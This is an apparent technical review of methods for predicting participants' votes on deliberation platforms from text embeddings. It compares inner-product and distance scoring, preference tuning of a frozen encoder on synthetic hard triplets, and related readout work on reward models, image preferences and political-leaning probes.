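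Raising the third weight from 0.22 to 1, with the others unchanged, moves the agreeing text far from the anchor, so the distance margin falls from 0.28 to −0.16 and the loss rises. The inner-product margin instead rises from 0.25 to 0.62, because the anchor has a positive position and moving the agreeing text further in the positive direction adds to its score. The inner-product fit can therefore reward the wording of a statement the participant liked, whereas the distance fit would learn to ignore the change in wording.

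With the third weight at 1, a text that takes the opposite stance in the new wording scores 0.34 by inner product, while the participant's own text scores 0.27. Other participants' votes would usually correct such a map if the new wording were unrelated to opinion in those votes. But on real platforms wording often correlates with opinion, so the votes may never correct the error, and it then shows up in the hard triplets.

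A direct test would be to fit the map with the distance scorer and then drop the item-norm term only when scoring. If accuracy on hard triplets stayed near 81%, the benefit would have come from fitting. The paper does not report this test, but the table gives some reason to expect accuracy to stay near that level, since removing the term would raise the average margin in nine datasets.

### A shortcut to popularity

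The following analysis is based on the formulas, not on Blair and colleagues' experiments. The embeddings on a topic may share a large common part. Call the average embedding μ. Its squared length equals the average cosine between the texts. The encoder gave cosines of 0.87 and 0.82 to texts on the same subject that differed in stance or in nearly all their words. If the average for a whole topic were 0.8, μ would have length 0.89, and the differences between texts would account for only a fifth of each embedding's squared length.

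With the shared-map distance, μ has no effect, because it cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. In the inner product it remains, and the margin becomes

⟨Lᵀμ, z(p) − z(n)⟩ + ⟨Lᵀ(ψ(a) − μ), z(p) − z(n)⟩

Because the first part doesn't contain the anchor, it adds the same amount for every participant. Fitting can therefore make it encode which statements are popular.

In an invented example, two coordinates matter. The first is 0.9 for every text, and the second records how conciliatory the text is. A rank-1 map with both weights equal to 1 puts a blunt participant (second coordinate −0.2) at 0.7 and a conciliatory one (0.2) at 1.1. It puts a blunt statement (−0.3) at 0.6 and a conciliatory one (0.3) at 1.2.

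| | Blunt statement | Conciliatory statement |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt participant, inner product | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Conciliatory participant, inner product | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Blunt participant, distance score | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Conciliatory participant, distance score | −0.25 | −0.01 |

Scoring by inner product predicts that both participants prefer the conciliatory statement. If most people do like conciliatory statements, that is a good prediction, and the map needs hardly any information from the anchors to make it. Scoring by distance predicts that each participant prefers the statement that resembles their own text. The same issue arises with the neutral point of the directional model, whose location Lewis and King note is critical to directional voting and irrelevant to proximity voting. Here the common part has put everyone on the same side of the neutral point.

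The distance scorer can learn popularity only by placing popular statements near most of the anchors, which is harder when the anchors are spread out. With separate maps for anchors and statements, the scorer can again learn popularity easily, because the maps can send μ to different points, which shifts every anchor by the same amount relative to the statements.

Storing popularity would help with real votes but much less with hard triplets, except on topics where nearly all the anchors take the same side. Both alternatives to the shared-map distance fit this pattern, since they match or nearly match its accuracy on real votes but lose over seven points on hard triplets. Overfitting could also explain part of the larger separate-map model's loss. Subtracting the topic's average embedding from every text's embedding before fitting the inner product would test the popularity explanation with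 very little computation. If the common part is the cause, accuracy on hard triplets should rise from 73% towards 81%.

### The same choice in recommender systems

Recommender systems face a similar problem, with users and products in place of participants and statements. The traditional method, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a list of numbers and scores a pair by the inner product. Hsieh, Yang and colleagues proposed using distance instead in *Collaborative Metric Learning* (2017). Their main argument was based on the triangle inequality, by which the distance between two points is never more than the length of a detour through a third. If a user is close to two films, the films must therefore be fairly close to each other. The inner product does not guarantee this. For a user at (1, 0), films at (3, 4) and (3, −4) both score 3, but their inner product with each other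 is −7.

The fitting procedure resembles the one for the preference map. *Hierarchical Latent Relation Modeling for Collaborative Metric Learning* (2021) describes it as training on triplets of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user didn't choose. The loss falls to zero once the chosen item is closer to the user than the other item by a fixed margin, and no vector may be longer than one. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such cut-off and keeps falling slightly as the margin widens.

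Reports conflict on which score works better. *Metric Factorization* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) found that distance beat existing methods by a large margin, both at predicting ratings and at ranking items. But *Latent Relational Metric Learning via Memory-based Attention for Collaborative Ranking* (2017) objects that collaborative metric learning tries to fit everything a user likes into a single point, which becomes impossible in a large dataset. *Discrete Scale-invariant Metric Learning for Efficient Collaborative Filtering* (2025) adds that pushing a rejected item away from the user may move it towards the chosen item, because the loss ignores the distance between the two items. The paper therefore controls an angle at the rejected item instead of a fixed margin.

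The best-known defence of the inner product, *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020), compared it with similarity functions that a neural network learns, and didn't test distance. Rendle and colleagues repeated an influential experiment in which the learned functions had performed better. Each method had to rank one item the user had chosen among 100 random ones. With careful tuning, the inner product put the chosen film in the top ten for 72.9% of MovieLens users, compared with 70.9% for the neural method and 45.4% for ranking films by popularity alone.

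This reversal is a reason to be cautious about reports that distance outperforms the inner product, since a badly tuned baseline can make almost any new method look good. Blair and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because they used validation votes to choose every scorer's settings.

Rendle and colleagues also gave each user and each item a bias, a number added to the inner product. An item's bias can reflect that nearly everyone likes it. The ideal-point scorer can likewise be written as an inner product with a bias of −‖z(x)‖² for each statement. A recommender has to learn the bias from people's past choices, but the preference map computes it from the text, even for a statement with no votes.

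Both scores allow fast search, so speed is no reason to choose the inner product. Rendle and colleagues stress that fast search methods can find the highest inner products among millions of items in a few milliseconds, and Hsieh and colleagues point to equally fast methods for finding nearest neighbours. An inner-product search can also rank statements by their distance from z(a), if each statement's position gets its squared length as an extra coordinate and the query is the vector (2z(a), −1).

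### When only a distance will do

All these comparisons concern one person ranking several items, whereas clustering compares people with each other. The inner-product fit doesn't have to place participants with similar opinions close together, because moving a statement further out along the right direction raises its score just as well. An organiser can still run k-means on the resulting points, but the distances it uses are not the scores that the fit trained. The ideal-point scorer does train distances, though its clusters on Remesh were not reliably better than those from the unmodified embedding.

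Choosing statements to represent a group is a facility-location problem, like deciding where to build a fire station so that everyone lives near it. The inner product can fail badly at this. Suppose five participants are at −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the candidate statements are at −3, 0 and 3. The total distances from the statements to the participants are 16, 3 and 14, so the statement at 0 wins. The total inner products are −3, 0 and 3, so the statement at 3 wins, although no participant is near it. The total inner product depends only on the participants' average position, which is 0.2 here, so the most extreme statement on that side of zero wins.

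For a slate, the organiser should also take the square root of each ideal-point score before adding them up. Many guarantees for facility-location methods depend on the triangle inequality, which squared distances violate. For points at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Taking the root doesn't change any participant's ranking, but it can change the winner. Suppose participants are at 0, 0 and 3. The total distance is 3 for a statement at 0 and 4 for a statement at 1, so the statement at 0 wins. With squared distances, the totals are 9 and 6, so the statement at 1 wins, because squaring gives the participant at 3 much more influence.

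## Is projecting a frozen encoder better than fine-tuning it?

The projection orders 77.6% of real triplets correctly, compared with 68.6% for the encoder that Blair and colleagues fine-tuned. But the projection uses votes from the topic and the fine-tuning doesn't, so most of the gap could come from the votes. A fairer comparison would be with an encoder fine-tuned on the same votes, which they did not test. When they fitted a projection on top of the fine-tuned encoder, it did about as well as the plain projection on real votes and clearly better on hard triplets.

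### Signal and nuisance in a cosine

Suppose that a topic's differences of opinion lie in a subspace S of the embedding space. Every embedding ψ(x) is then the sum of a part inside S, written ψ_S(x), and a part at right angles to it, ψ_⊥(x). The inner product of a vector inside S with one at right angles to it is zero, so the cosine margin of a triplet splits into two terms:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

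Δ_S = ⟨ψ_S(a), ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n)⟩

Δ_T = ⟨ψ_⊥(a), ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n)⟩

Blair and colleagues call Δ_S the preference signal and Δ_T the nuisance, which covers wording, style and anything else that doesn't affect whether someone would endorse a text. Cosine treats all coordinates alike, so it gives both terms a weight of one. In the two-dimensional picture with a stance axis and a wording axis, Δ_S was 0.84 and Δ_T was −1.12.

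A projection onto S removes Δ_T, but finding S takes votes. Fine-tuning on synthetic text tries to shrink Δ_T without them.

### Decorrelated preference tuning

Blair and colleagues call their procedure decorrelated preference tuning, or DPT. They started from 2,000 political and social issues from the debate site Kialo and the data behind the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions. GPT-4o-mini screened out questions that were purely factual, too technical or not really in dispute. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five short opinions on each issue, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o turned a sample of these opinions into hard triplets, using the same prompt as for the test set. None of this material comes from the eleven test datasets.

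Fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the encoder's original weight matrices and adds a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 16. This rank is unrelated to the 20 dimensions of the projection, and the tuned encoder still produces 768 numbers per text. The loss is again Bradley-Terry, with cosine as the score.

One run uses 750 triplets in batches of 16, for 46 steps, and takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. (The pool of available triplets is 2,000 in the first version of the paper by Blair and colleagues and 10,000 in the revised version.) Higher-rank corrections reduce accuracy at this scale. With rank 64, accuracy on real votes dropped to 63.8%, below the unmodified encoder's 65.2%.

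The choice of loss hardly matters. InfoNCE, a common loss for training encoders, reached 68.6% on real votes, against 68.7% for Bradley-Terry. InfoNCE trains the model to pick out each anchor's agreeing text from a group that also contains its opposing text and the agreeing texts of the 15 other anchors in the batch.

DPT still depends somewhat on votes. Blair and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of triplets and the rank on a validation split. They don't say what the split contained, but in a closely related experiment they used validation votes from the eleven datasets. An organiser can reuse their settings on a new topic without any votes, but accuracy on that topic may be slightly lower than reported.

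### Why hard triplets should reduce the nuisance

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a reason to expect DPT to work. It concerns scorers of the form

score(a, x) = ψ_S(a)ᵀ B ψ_S(x) + λ⟨ψ_⊥(a), ψ_⊥(x)⟩

where B is any fixed symmetric weighting inside the preference subspace and λ is the weight on the nuisance. Cosine is the case where λ = 1 and B weights all directions in S equally. The margin is Δ_B + λΔ_T, where Δ_B is the signal term reweighted by B, and the expected Bradley-Terry loss is

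R(B, λ) = E[log(1 + e^−(Δ_B + λΔ_T))]

The theorem needs one condition. Take all triplets with the same three parts inside S. Their average Δ_T must never be positive, and it must be negative for some share of the data. In other words, once the opinions are fixed, wording on average favours the opposing text. Then

R(B, λ) < R(B, 1) for every λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The proof starts from the slope of R at λ = 0, which is the average of ℓ′(Δ_B) × Δ_T, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. Since a larger margin means a smaller loss, ℓ′ is always negative, and at λ = 0 it depends only on the parts inside S. Multiplying it by a Δ_T that is negative on average gives a positive average, so R is rising at λ = 0. R is also convex in λ, so its slope never decreases as λ grows, and R keeps rising up to λ = 1.

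For the triplet with Δ_S = 0.84 and Δ_T = −1.12, and B left as in cosine, the loss is 0.84 at λ = 1, 0.56 at λ = 0.5, 0.36 at λ = 0 and 0.13 at λ = −1. The whole proof depends on the positive slope at zero, which also means that some negative weight gives a lower loss than a weight of zero on hard triplets. A scorer with λ = −1 penalises shared wording. In the two-dimensional example, it gives the agreeing text 0.96 and the participant's own text −0.28, which is absurd. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early.

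Fine-tuning can over-correct, as a study of a related task shows. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) fine-tuned three encoders to find arguments for or against a given claim. In each training triplet, the negative example addressed the same claim but took the opposite side. For the strongest encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of retrieved arguments with the wrong stance fell from 39.7% to 2%. But on a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share with the right stance and the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. For a second encoder, Instructor-XL, it rose from 7.5% to 22.6%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, and they reduced it in sufficiently powerful encoders by varying the training examples.

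DPT has the same gap in its training data, because both rewrites stay on the anchor's subject. That probably does little harm in a conversation about a single policy. But an encoder that could tell support from opposition and could no longer tell subjects apart would be a problem in a conversation like Bowling Green's, which ranged from traffic to immigration.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem compares scorers on top of a fixed encoder, but DPT changes the encoder. LoRA adjusts weights inside the network, so training can change which directions encode opinion, how strongly they encode it, and the nuisance. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent lowers λ or that the result resembles any member of the family.

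One experiment by Blair and colleagues suggests that a lower λ isn't the main cause of the improvement. They rewrote each of 2,000 anchors four times so that they could pair an agreeing text in new or old wording with an opposing text in new or old wording.

| Training triplets | Agreeing text | Opposing text | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPT | new wording | old wording | 68.5% | 79.9% |
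| Only the opposing text hard | old wording | old wording | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Only the agreeing text hard | new wording | new wording | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Neither hard | old wording | new wording | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No tuning | | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

When neither text is hard, wording favours the agreeing text, which reverses the condition of the theorem. If training mainly adjusted λ, this version should raise the weight on wording and do worse than no tuning on hard triplets. Instead it gains 22.8 points, nearly three quarters of what standard DPT gains. The likeliest explanation is that any training that contrasts opposite stances strengthens the stance directions, which the theorem holds fixed as B. The hard construction still earns its place on real votes, where it is 4.2 points better than the version with neither text hard. (That version used settings chosen for standard DPT. With settings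 chosen for similar triplets of its own kind, such training reached 67.0% on real votes and 59.3% on hard triplets.)

The theorem does fit what happens when some labels are wrong. Its condition concerns an average, so a minority of bad triplets shouldn't undo the effect. Swapping the two texts in 10% of the training triplets left accuracy on real votes almost unchanged, at 68.5%, and lowered accuracy on hard triplets to 77.1%. With half the triplets swapped, the labels carry no information, and DPT ended up about where it started. The recipe also works with other prompts and generators. Accuracy on hard triplets stayed between 79.2% and 80.6% with two other prompts, and with GPT-4o-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-4o.

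The theorem concerns loss on hard triplets, and on real votes the same argument can give the opposite result. If people who agree tend to share words, Δ_T is positive on average even when the opinions are fixed, so the slope at zero is negative and some positive weight on wording lowers the loss. Training on real votes can therefore favor a model that keeps some wording in its score.

### The comparison

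| Encoder | Votes from the topic | Scorer | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | no | cosine | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Tuned with DPT | no | cosine | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Unmodified | yes | projection | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Tuned with DPT | yes | projection | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the votes | yes | cosine | not tested | not tested |

On real votes, the projection of the unmodified encoder beats DPT on all eleven datasets. The gap ranges from 1.4 points on foreign intervention to 16.5 on universal basic income, which has five test participants. The average gap is 9.0 points, or 7.1 without the four smallest Polis conversations. Part of the gap may come from the projection learning which statements are popular, which DPT cannot do.

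Blair and colleagues didn't fine-tune an encoder on the votes, although they summarise their result as a projection of frozen embeddings outperforming "full preference tuning" when votes are available. Their closest test was a nonlinear scorer, a small neural network on top of the frozen embeddings, fitted to the same votes. It reached 73.5% on real votes and 66.5% on hard triplets. This suggests that extra flexibility leads to overfitting on most of these datasets, but it's weak evidence about LoRA. The small network has to learn its transformation from the votes alone, whereas LoRA starts from the encoder's existing geometry and got useful results from 750 triplets. With Bowling Green's 1.36 million triplets, fine-tuning on the votes might well outperform the projection.

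The near-tie on hard triplets needs careful reading, partly because the two figures appear to weight the datasets differently. A scorer can also do well on hard triplets by over-correcting. If it ignored stance and always chose the text with fewer of the anchor's words, it would get nearly all of them right. DPT trains on triplets with this pattern, so some of its 80.0% could come from penalizing shared wording. The projection had no such training. The rise on real votes and the 71.1% from training in which neither text was hard both show that DPT didn't over-correct badly. Testing the tuned encoder on triplets where the agreeing text copies the anchor's wording would settle this, since a scorer with a negative λ can fail on them. Blair and colleagues made such triplets for training but report no accuracy on them.

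DPT helps some encoders much more than others. On hard triplets, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 78.7% for e5-large-v2, but only from 6.3% to 32.8% for BGE-large and from 8.2% to 27.4% for all-mpnet-base. After tuning, the last two still ranked the opposing text first about 70% of the time.

### A projection on the tuned encoder

To combine the two methods, Blair and colleagues repeated the rank-20 fit with embeddings from the tuned encoder and changed nothing else. The table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the change in points relative to projecting the unmodified encoder. The last column compares the average inner-product part of the margin on hard triplets.

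| Dataset | Real votes | Hard triplets | Inner-product margin, tuned ÷ unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 87.5% (−0.8) | 79.2% (+1.2) | 1.8 |
| Abortion, second survey | 86.3% (+0.8) | 86.8% (+4.0) | 1.8 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 76.0% (−0.7) | 77.4% (+9.9) | 5.9 |
| Campus protests | 76.5% (−0.4) | 92.2% (+6.8) | 1.8 |
| Foreign intervention | 66.5% (−0.5) | 88.0% (+7.2) | 1.3 |
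| Right to assemble | 76.4% (+1.5) | 83.6% (+11.8) | 2.0 |
| Seattle minimum wage | 76.2% (+1.6) | 100.0% (+1.5) | 2.1 |
| Bowling Green | 73.9% (+1.7) | 93.8% (+9.6) | 1.1 |
| Brexit | 91.5% (+8.1) | 88.8% (+9.6) | 3.9 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 75.5% (−0.2) | 85.2% (+7.8) | 4.4 |
| Universal basic income | 72.1% (−6.3) | 86.7% (0.0) | 1.8 |

Accuracy on real votes barely changes except for Brexit and universal basic income. Those two large changes nearly cancel out and are based on nine test participants in total. On hard triplets, accuracy rises in ten datasets and falls in none.

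Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to how the projection's settings were chosen. They were selected on validation votes, which are real votes, and some wording directions happen to track opinion in them. Selection therefore favours maps that include those directions, which then push towards the wrong answer on hard triplets. DPT weakens the wording directions before the fit begins, so fewer of them end up in the map. This explanation is plausible, but selection may not be the cause. The reversed version of the theorem's argument shows that fitting the training votes alone already favours the use of wording.

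How much the embeddings vary with wording may also matter. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers fitted to frozen representations. These classifiers are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, and a direction with high variance needs only a small weight to affect the output. If one direction has nine times the variance of another, it can have the same effect with a third of the weight and a ninth of the penalty. The fit therefore favours high-variance directions, even those related to the answer only by accident. A penalty on the weights of L would have the same effect on a preference map. If wording varies more than stance in the embeddings, as the low cosine scores on hard triplets suggest, the fit would favour wording.

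Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, a misleading feature agreed with the correct label 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. Whitening brought test accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. It needs no votes or synthetic text, so it would be an easy alternative to DPT as preparation for a projection, but Blair and colleagues did not try it. On a topic with few texts, whitening could make results worse by inflating directions in which the texts barely vary. Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this, and an organiser could also estimate them from a large collection of texts on other topics.

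### How far two fitted maps overlap

Blair and colleagues offer two measurements in support of their account. One uses principal angles to compare the 20-dimensional subspace fitted on the unmodified encoder with the one fitted on the tuned encoder. The first angle is between the two directions, one from each subspace, that are most closely aligned. Each later angle is found the same way among directions at right angles to those already used, until there are 20. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the largest cosine of these angles is 0.95, the median 0.80 and the smallest 0.17, which correspond to angles of about 18, 37 and 80 degrees.

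For two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the largest cosine would be roughly 0.3 and the median about 0.13. The two fits clearly have a lot in common, even allowing for embeddings that don't fill all 768 dimensions evenly. Blair and colleagues interpret the shared directions as the preference subspace, and suggest that the few directions without a counterpart encode the wording in the unmodified encoder's map.

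The measurement doesn't establish that last step. Principal angles ignore how far a map stretches each direction, so a direction with almost no effect on any score counts as much as the most important one. A small dataset also leaves many weights near their random starting values, which could make two fits differ even on the same encoder. Comparing two fits that differ only in their random seed would show how small the smallest cosine normally gets. A more direct test would be to remove the unmatched directions from the unmodified encoder's map and check whether accuracy on hard triplets rises.

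The other measurement, the inner-product margin, grew in every dataset after tuning, by a factor of 1.1 to 5.9. Blair and colleagues conclude that the same 20 dimensions extract a stronger preference signal. But margins also depend on the scale of the map, and the two fits may well have different scales. Growth in the margin also doesn't closely match gains in accuracy. In Bowling Green the margin grew by a factor of only 1.1 while accuracy rose by 9.6 points, and for universal basic income it grew by a factor of 1.8 with no change in accuracy. Dividing each average margin by its standard deviation would remove the effect of scale.

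### No votes, few votes, many votes

Before anyone has voted, an organiser can't fit a projection, so the tuned encoder is the better option. Blair and colleagues have published theirs. Their encoder's improvement over ordinary cosine is a modest 2.0 points when each of the 442 test participants counts equally, with higher accuracy for 52% of them and lower accuracy for 31%. They also propose generating hard triplets about the topic at hand, which would need no votes, but leave this to future work.

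On average, the projection overtakes the fine-tuned encoder at about 50 triplets. Topics differ widely, though, so with only a few votes it's safer to compare the two on votes held out from fitting. The published learning curve covers only a projection on the unmodified encoder, not one on the fine-tuned encoder.

The projection is the better choice when there are at least several hundred triplets from a good number of participants, and fitting it on the tuned encoder does not appear to hurt results on real votes. An organiser can therefore embed every text with the tuned encoder from the start, rank statements by cosine at first, and fit a projection to the same stored embeddings once enough people have voted. The gain on hard triplets matters most if the conversation will include machine-written statements. A conversation with as many votes as Bowling Green's could also justify fine-tuning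 on the votes themselves, but this requires separate encoder weights for the topic and re-embedding every text after each round of training.

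## Do simple readouts find preferences in other frozen models?

Several teams have predicted people's choices with a readout, a small model fitted on top of fixed features. Their experiments all differ somewhat from that of Blair and colleagues, who fitted a linear map to votes using a general-purpose text encoder. Some start from a model already trained on human preferences. Others replace the linear map with a small neural network, or predict a writer's politics instead of a reader's vote.

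### Shared rewards, personal weights

The mathematically closest methods come from work on chatbots. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score an answer to a prompt. It normally gives each answer one score for everybody, which averages over people who want different things. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each answer several scores and each user a personal weighting of them.

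Let e(x) be the 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model computes for an answer x just before its final score. A matrix A turns them into B numbers, called basis rewards. User u has a vector w_u of B weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The user's score for the answer is

r_u(x) = w_uᵀ A e(x)

Bose and colleagues fit A and all the weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss. They average the loss within each user first, so users with many comparisons count no more than others. For a new user, they keep A fixed and learn only that user's weights from a handful of comparisons. They used validation data to choose B from a range of 2 to 50.

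This is the inner-product scorer, except that w_u, learned from the user's choices, replaces Lᵀψ(a), the position read from the participant's text. The weights can't be negative, which matters when opinions are divided. If one basis reward r favours raising the minimum wage, no allowed weight on it can represent an opponent, so the fit needs a second basis reward close to −r. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then give a score of about 0.6r, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give about −0.6r.

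The table gives accuracy for users whose choices played no part in fitting A.

| Data | Reward model's own score | One linear reward for everybody | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new annotators | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, 643 new users | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suit the method unusually well because Bose and colleagues created each one as a random weighting of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. PRISM is a better test because it contains real feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on chatbot answers. But each new PRISM user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, so a ten-point gain is surprising.

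### A gain that didn't recur

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, reran LoRe as a baseline and found no such gain. On new PRISM users, LoRe reached 59.7%, against 60.2% for one shared reward, although each user supplied nearly ten comparisons. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and prepared the data differently, so this wasn't an exact replication. The shared reward did about equally well in both studies (61.0% and 60.2%), but the gain from personal weights differed.

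Their own method accounts for the uncertainty in a user's weights after only a few comparisons. It represents each user as a probability distribution in a shared space. Each comparison gives an estimate of the distribution's centre along with a variance, and estimates with lower variance count for more. Combining four equally uncertain comparisons reduces the variance to a quarter of that from one. The space also contains a reference distribution for each basis reward, and the closer the user's distribution is to it, the larger the user's weight on that reward.

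The method uses 8 basis rewards, or 12 for PRISM, and accuracy fell slightly with more. Its accuracy on new PRISM users is 61.6%, only 1.4 points above the shared reward. The advantage is 4.6 points for simulated users with very diverse tastes. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model, so these results can't show what a frozen one contains. But they suggest that personal differences are much harder to learn from real people's comparisons than from simulated users'.

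### Principal components of the differences

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find their basis rewards with principal component analysis (PCA) instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model. For each of 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one to get a difference vector z. PCA then finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a basis reward, and they use the top 100 in their experiments.

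PCA makes little use of people's choices. It centres the vectors z and finds directions from the average of the products zzᵀ. If every person had chosen the other answer, each z would become −z, but the products and the directions would stay the same. The directions therefore show how answers to the same prompt differ, not which answer people like. Information about preferences has to come from the frozen model or from the example choices that Luo and colleagues later use to weight the directions, with more weight going to directions that better predict those choices.

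They tested this on five kinds of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour, with five example choices for each, so the "users" are kinds of preference rather than people.

| Frozen model | One fitted direction, no examples | 100 random directions, weighted by the examples | 100 principal directions, weighted by the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
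| Llama-3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

(For the two reward models, the random column gives the better of two ways of drawing the directions.)

With the smaller reward model, random directions provided almost three quarters of the gain, so most of the gain came from the five examples. In both reward models, the first principal direction was the most accurate overall. Preference training may have caused this by making answers differ most along the line from bad to good.

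The chat model is the nearest thing here to a general model, although developers usually train chat models on human preferences too. Its gain from the principal directions is 5.0 points, compared with 18.6 for the smaller reward model. (The paper's text puts the chat model's gain at 26% over the single direction, but according to its table that is the relative gain over random directions.)

### Ideal points learned from choices

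Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, learn an ideal point for each user. In the distance version of their method, a user's score for an item is

U_u(x) = −‖f(e(x)) − f(a_u)‖²

where e(x) is the item's embedding, a_u is the user's ideal point and f is a small neural network with two layers. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points that all users share. A newcomer therefore needs only K weights, which keeps the number of comparisons low. The drawback is that an average can't lie outside the region between the prototypes, so someone with more extreme views than any prototype gets the wrong position. A second version of PAL scores by inner product.

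The most relevant experiment uses Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues fitted the inner-product version to frozen embeddings from CLIP-H, a general model that matches images with captions. Accuracy rose from 62.6% with CLIP-H's own similarity score to 70.5%. They then repeated the fit on PickScore, a model already trained on people's choices between images, and got 70.2%, so the earlier preference training gave the readout no advantage.

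However, the result concerns shared taste. Chen and colleagues found that a single prototype was enough to beat PickScore, and they suspect that strict instructions to annotators make such datasets too uniform. On an earlier version of the test set, the distance version reached 69.3% and the inner-product version 71.1%, though the two differ in more than the scoring rule.

In another experiment, a model was less accurate when frozen than when fine-tuned. The data were summaries of Reddit posts, with one group of artificial users always preferring the longer summary and the other the shorter. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, the frozen version got 74.7% right and the fine-tuned version 91.6%. Although length is a very simple property of a text, the small network didn't recover it reliably from the frozen features.

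### Weights from votes or a point from text

A user who has made no comparisons has no personal weights. Chen and colleagues suggest starting newcomers from the average of all known users, which gives them all the same predictions. Blair and colleagues' map can distinguish between newcomers once each has written an opinion.

Which source is better probably depends on the subject. Someone who writes about abortion on a deliberation platform states the opinion that the map has to place. But a recipe request to a chatbot reveals little about whether the person likes long answers, so a few of their choices should be more informative. PRISM records people's stated preferences as well as their ratings, so it could be used to compare positions read from text directly with weights learned from choices.

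### Designers and the noise floor

Preferences in graphic design are much harder to predict. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. The readouts were small neural networks on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a general encoder for text and images.

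The first readout scored each image separately and picked the panel's majority choice in 58.3% of pairs. Changing the network's size, the regularisation and the form of the labels moved this figure by about 1.1 points either way. Zhu and colleagues call this spread the noise floor. A smaller improvement could be due to the choice of settings.

A readout that takes both images as input at once reached 61.1%, clearly above the floor. Unlike a difference between two separate scores, it can represent judgments that depend on the two images together. But accuracy fell back to 58.6% when the criterion was also added to the text input, so the gain may be fragile.

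The highest accuracy a readout could reach depends on how much the designers disagree, not on the noise floor. They split three to two on 47% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, 13 points above the best readout. This figure is inflated because the majority includes that designer's own vote. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 60% from the same vote splits. Two designers chosen at random agree on about 58% of pairs. A designer from outside the panel would probably score between 60% and 74%, so the readout may be closer to human performance than the published gap suggests.

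Disagreement among the designers can't fully explain the low accuracy, because even when all five chose the same image, the best readout picked it only 65.3% of the time. The encoder may lose details that designers care about, such as letter spacing, or 80 prompts per criterion may be too few to learn from. Fine-tuning the encoder on the designers' choices lowered accuracy to 52.8%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning on so little data can easily overfit.

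### Party lines inside a language model

Political leaning is far easier to read out. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had chat models write in the voice of named US legislators. They fitted linear probes to the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. The probes predicted each legislator's DW-NOMINATE score, a position on the liberal–conservative axis estimated from roll-call votes. However, the models may simply have learned the legislators' reputations from their training data.

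Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used texts instead of names. They fitted a linear probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head reached 90% accuracy, and heads in several other layers exceeded 80%. All the texts were in English, but directions computed from them shifted the model's answers to a political questionnaire in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the leaning they capture doesn't depend on English vocabulary.

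Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted probes to the same chat model using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, each labeled with its author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe ranked the Republican tweet above the Democratic one in 94.5% of pairs (93.5% by a more conservative estimate). When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4% of tweets. Pairwise ranking and single-tweet accuracy are different measures, but the gap suggests that the features hold more information about party than the model's answers do.

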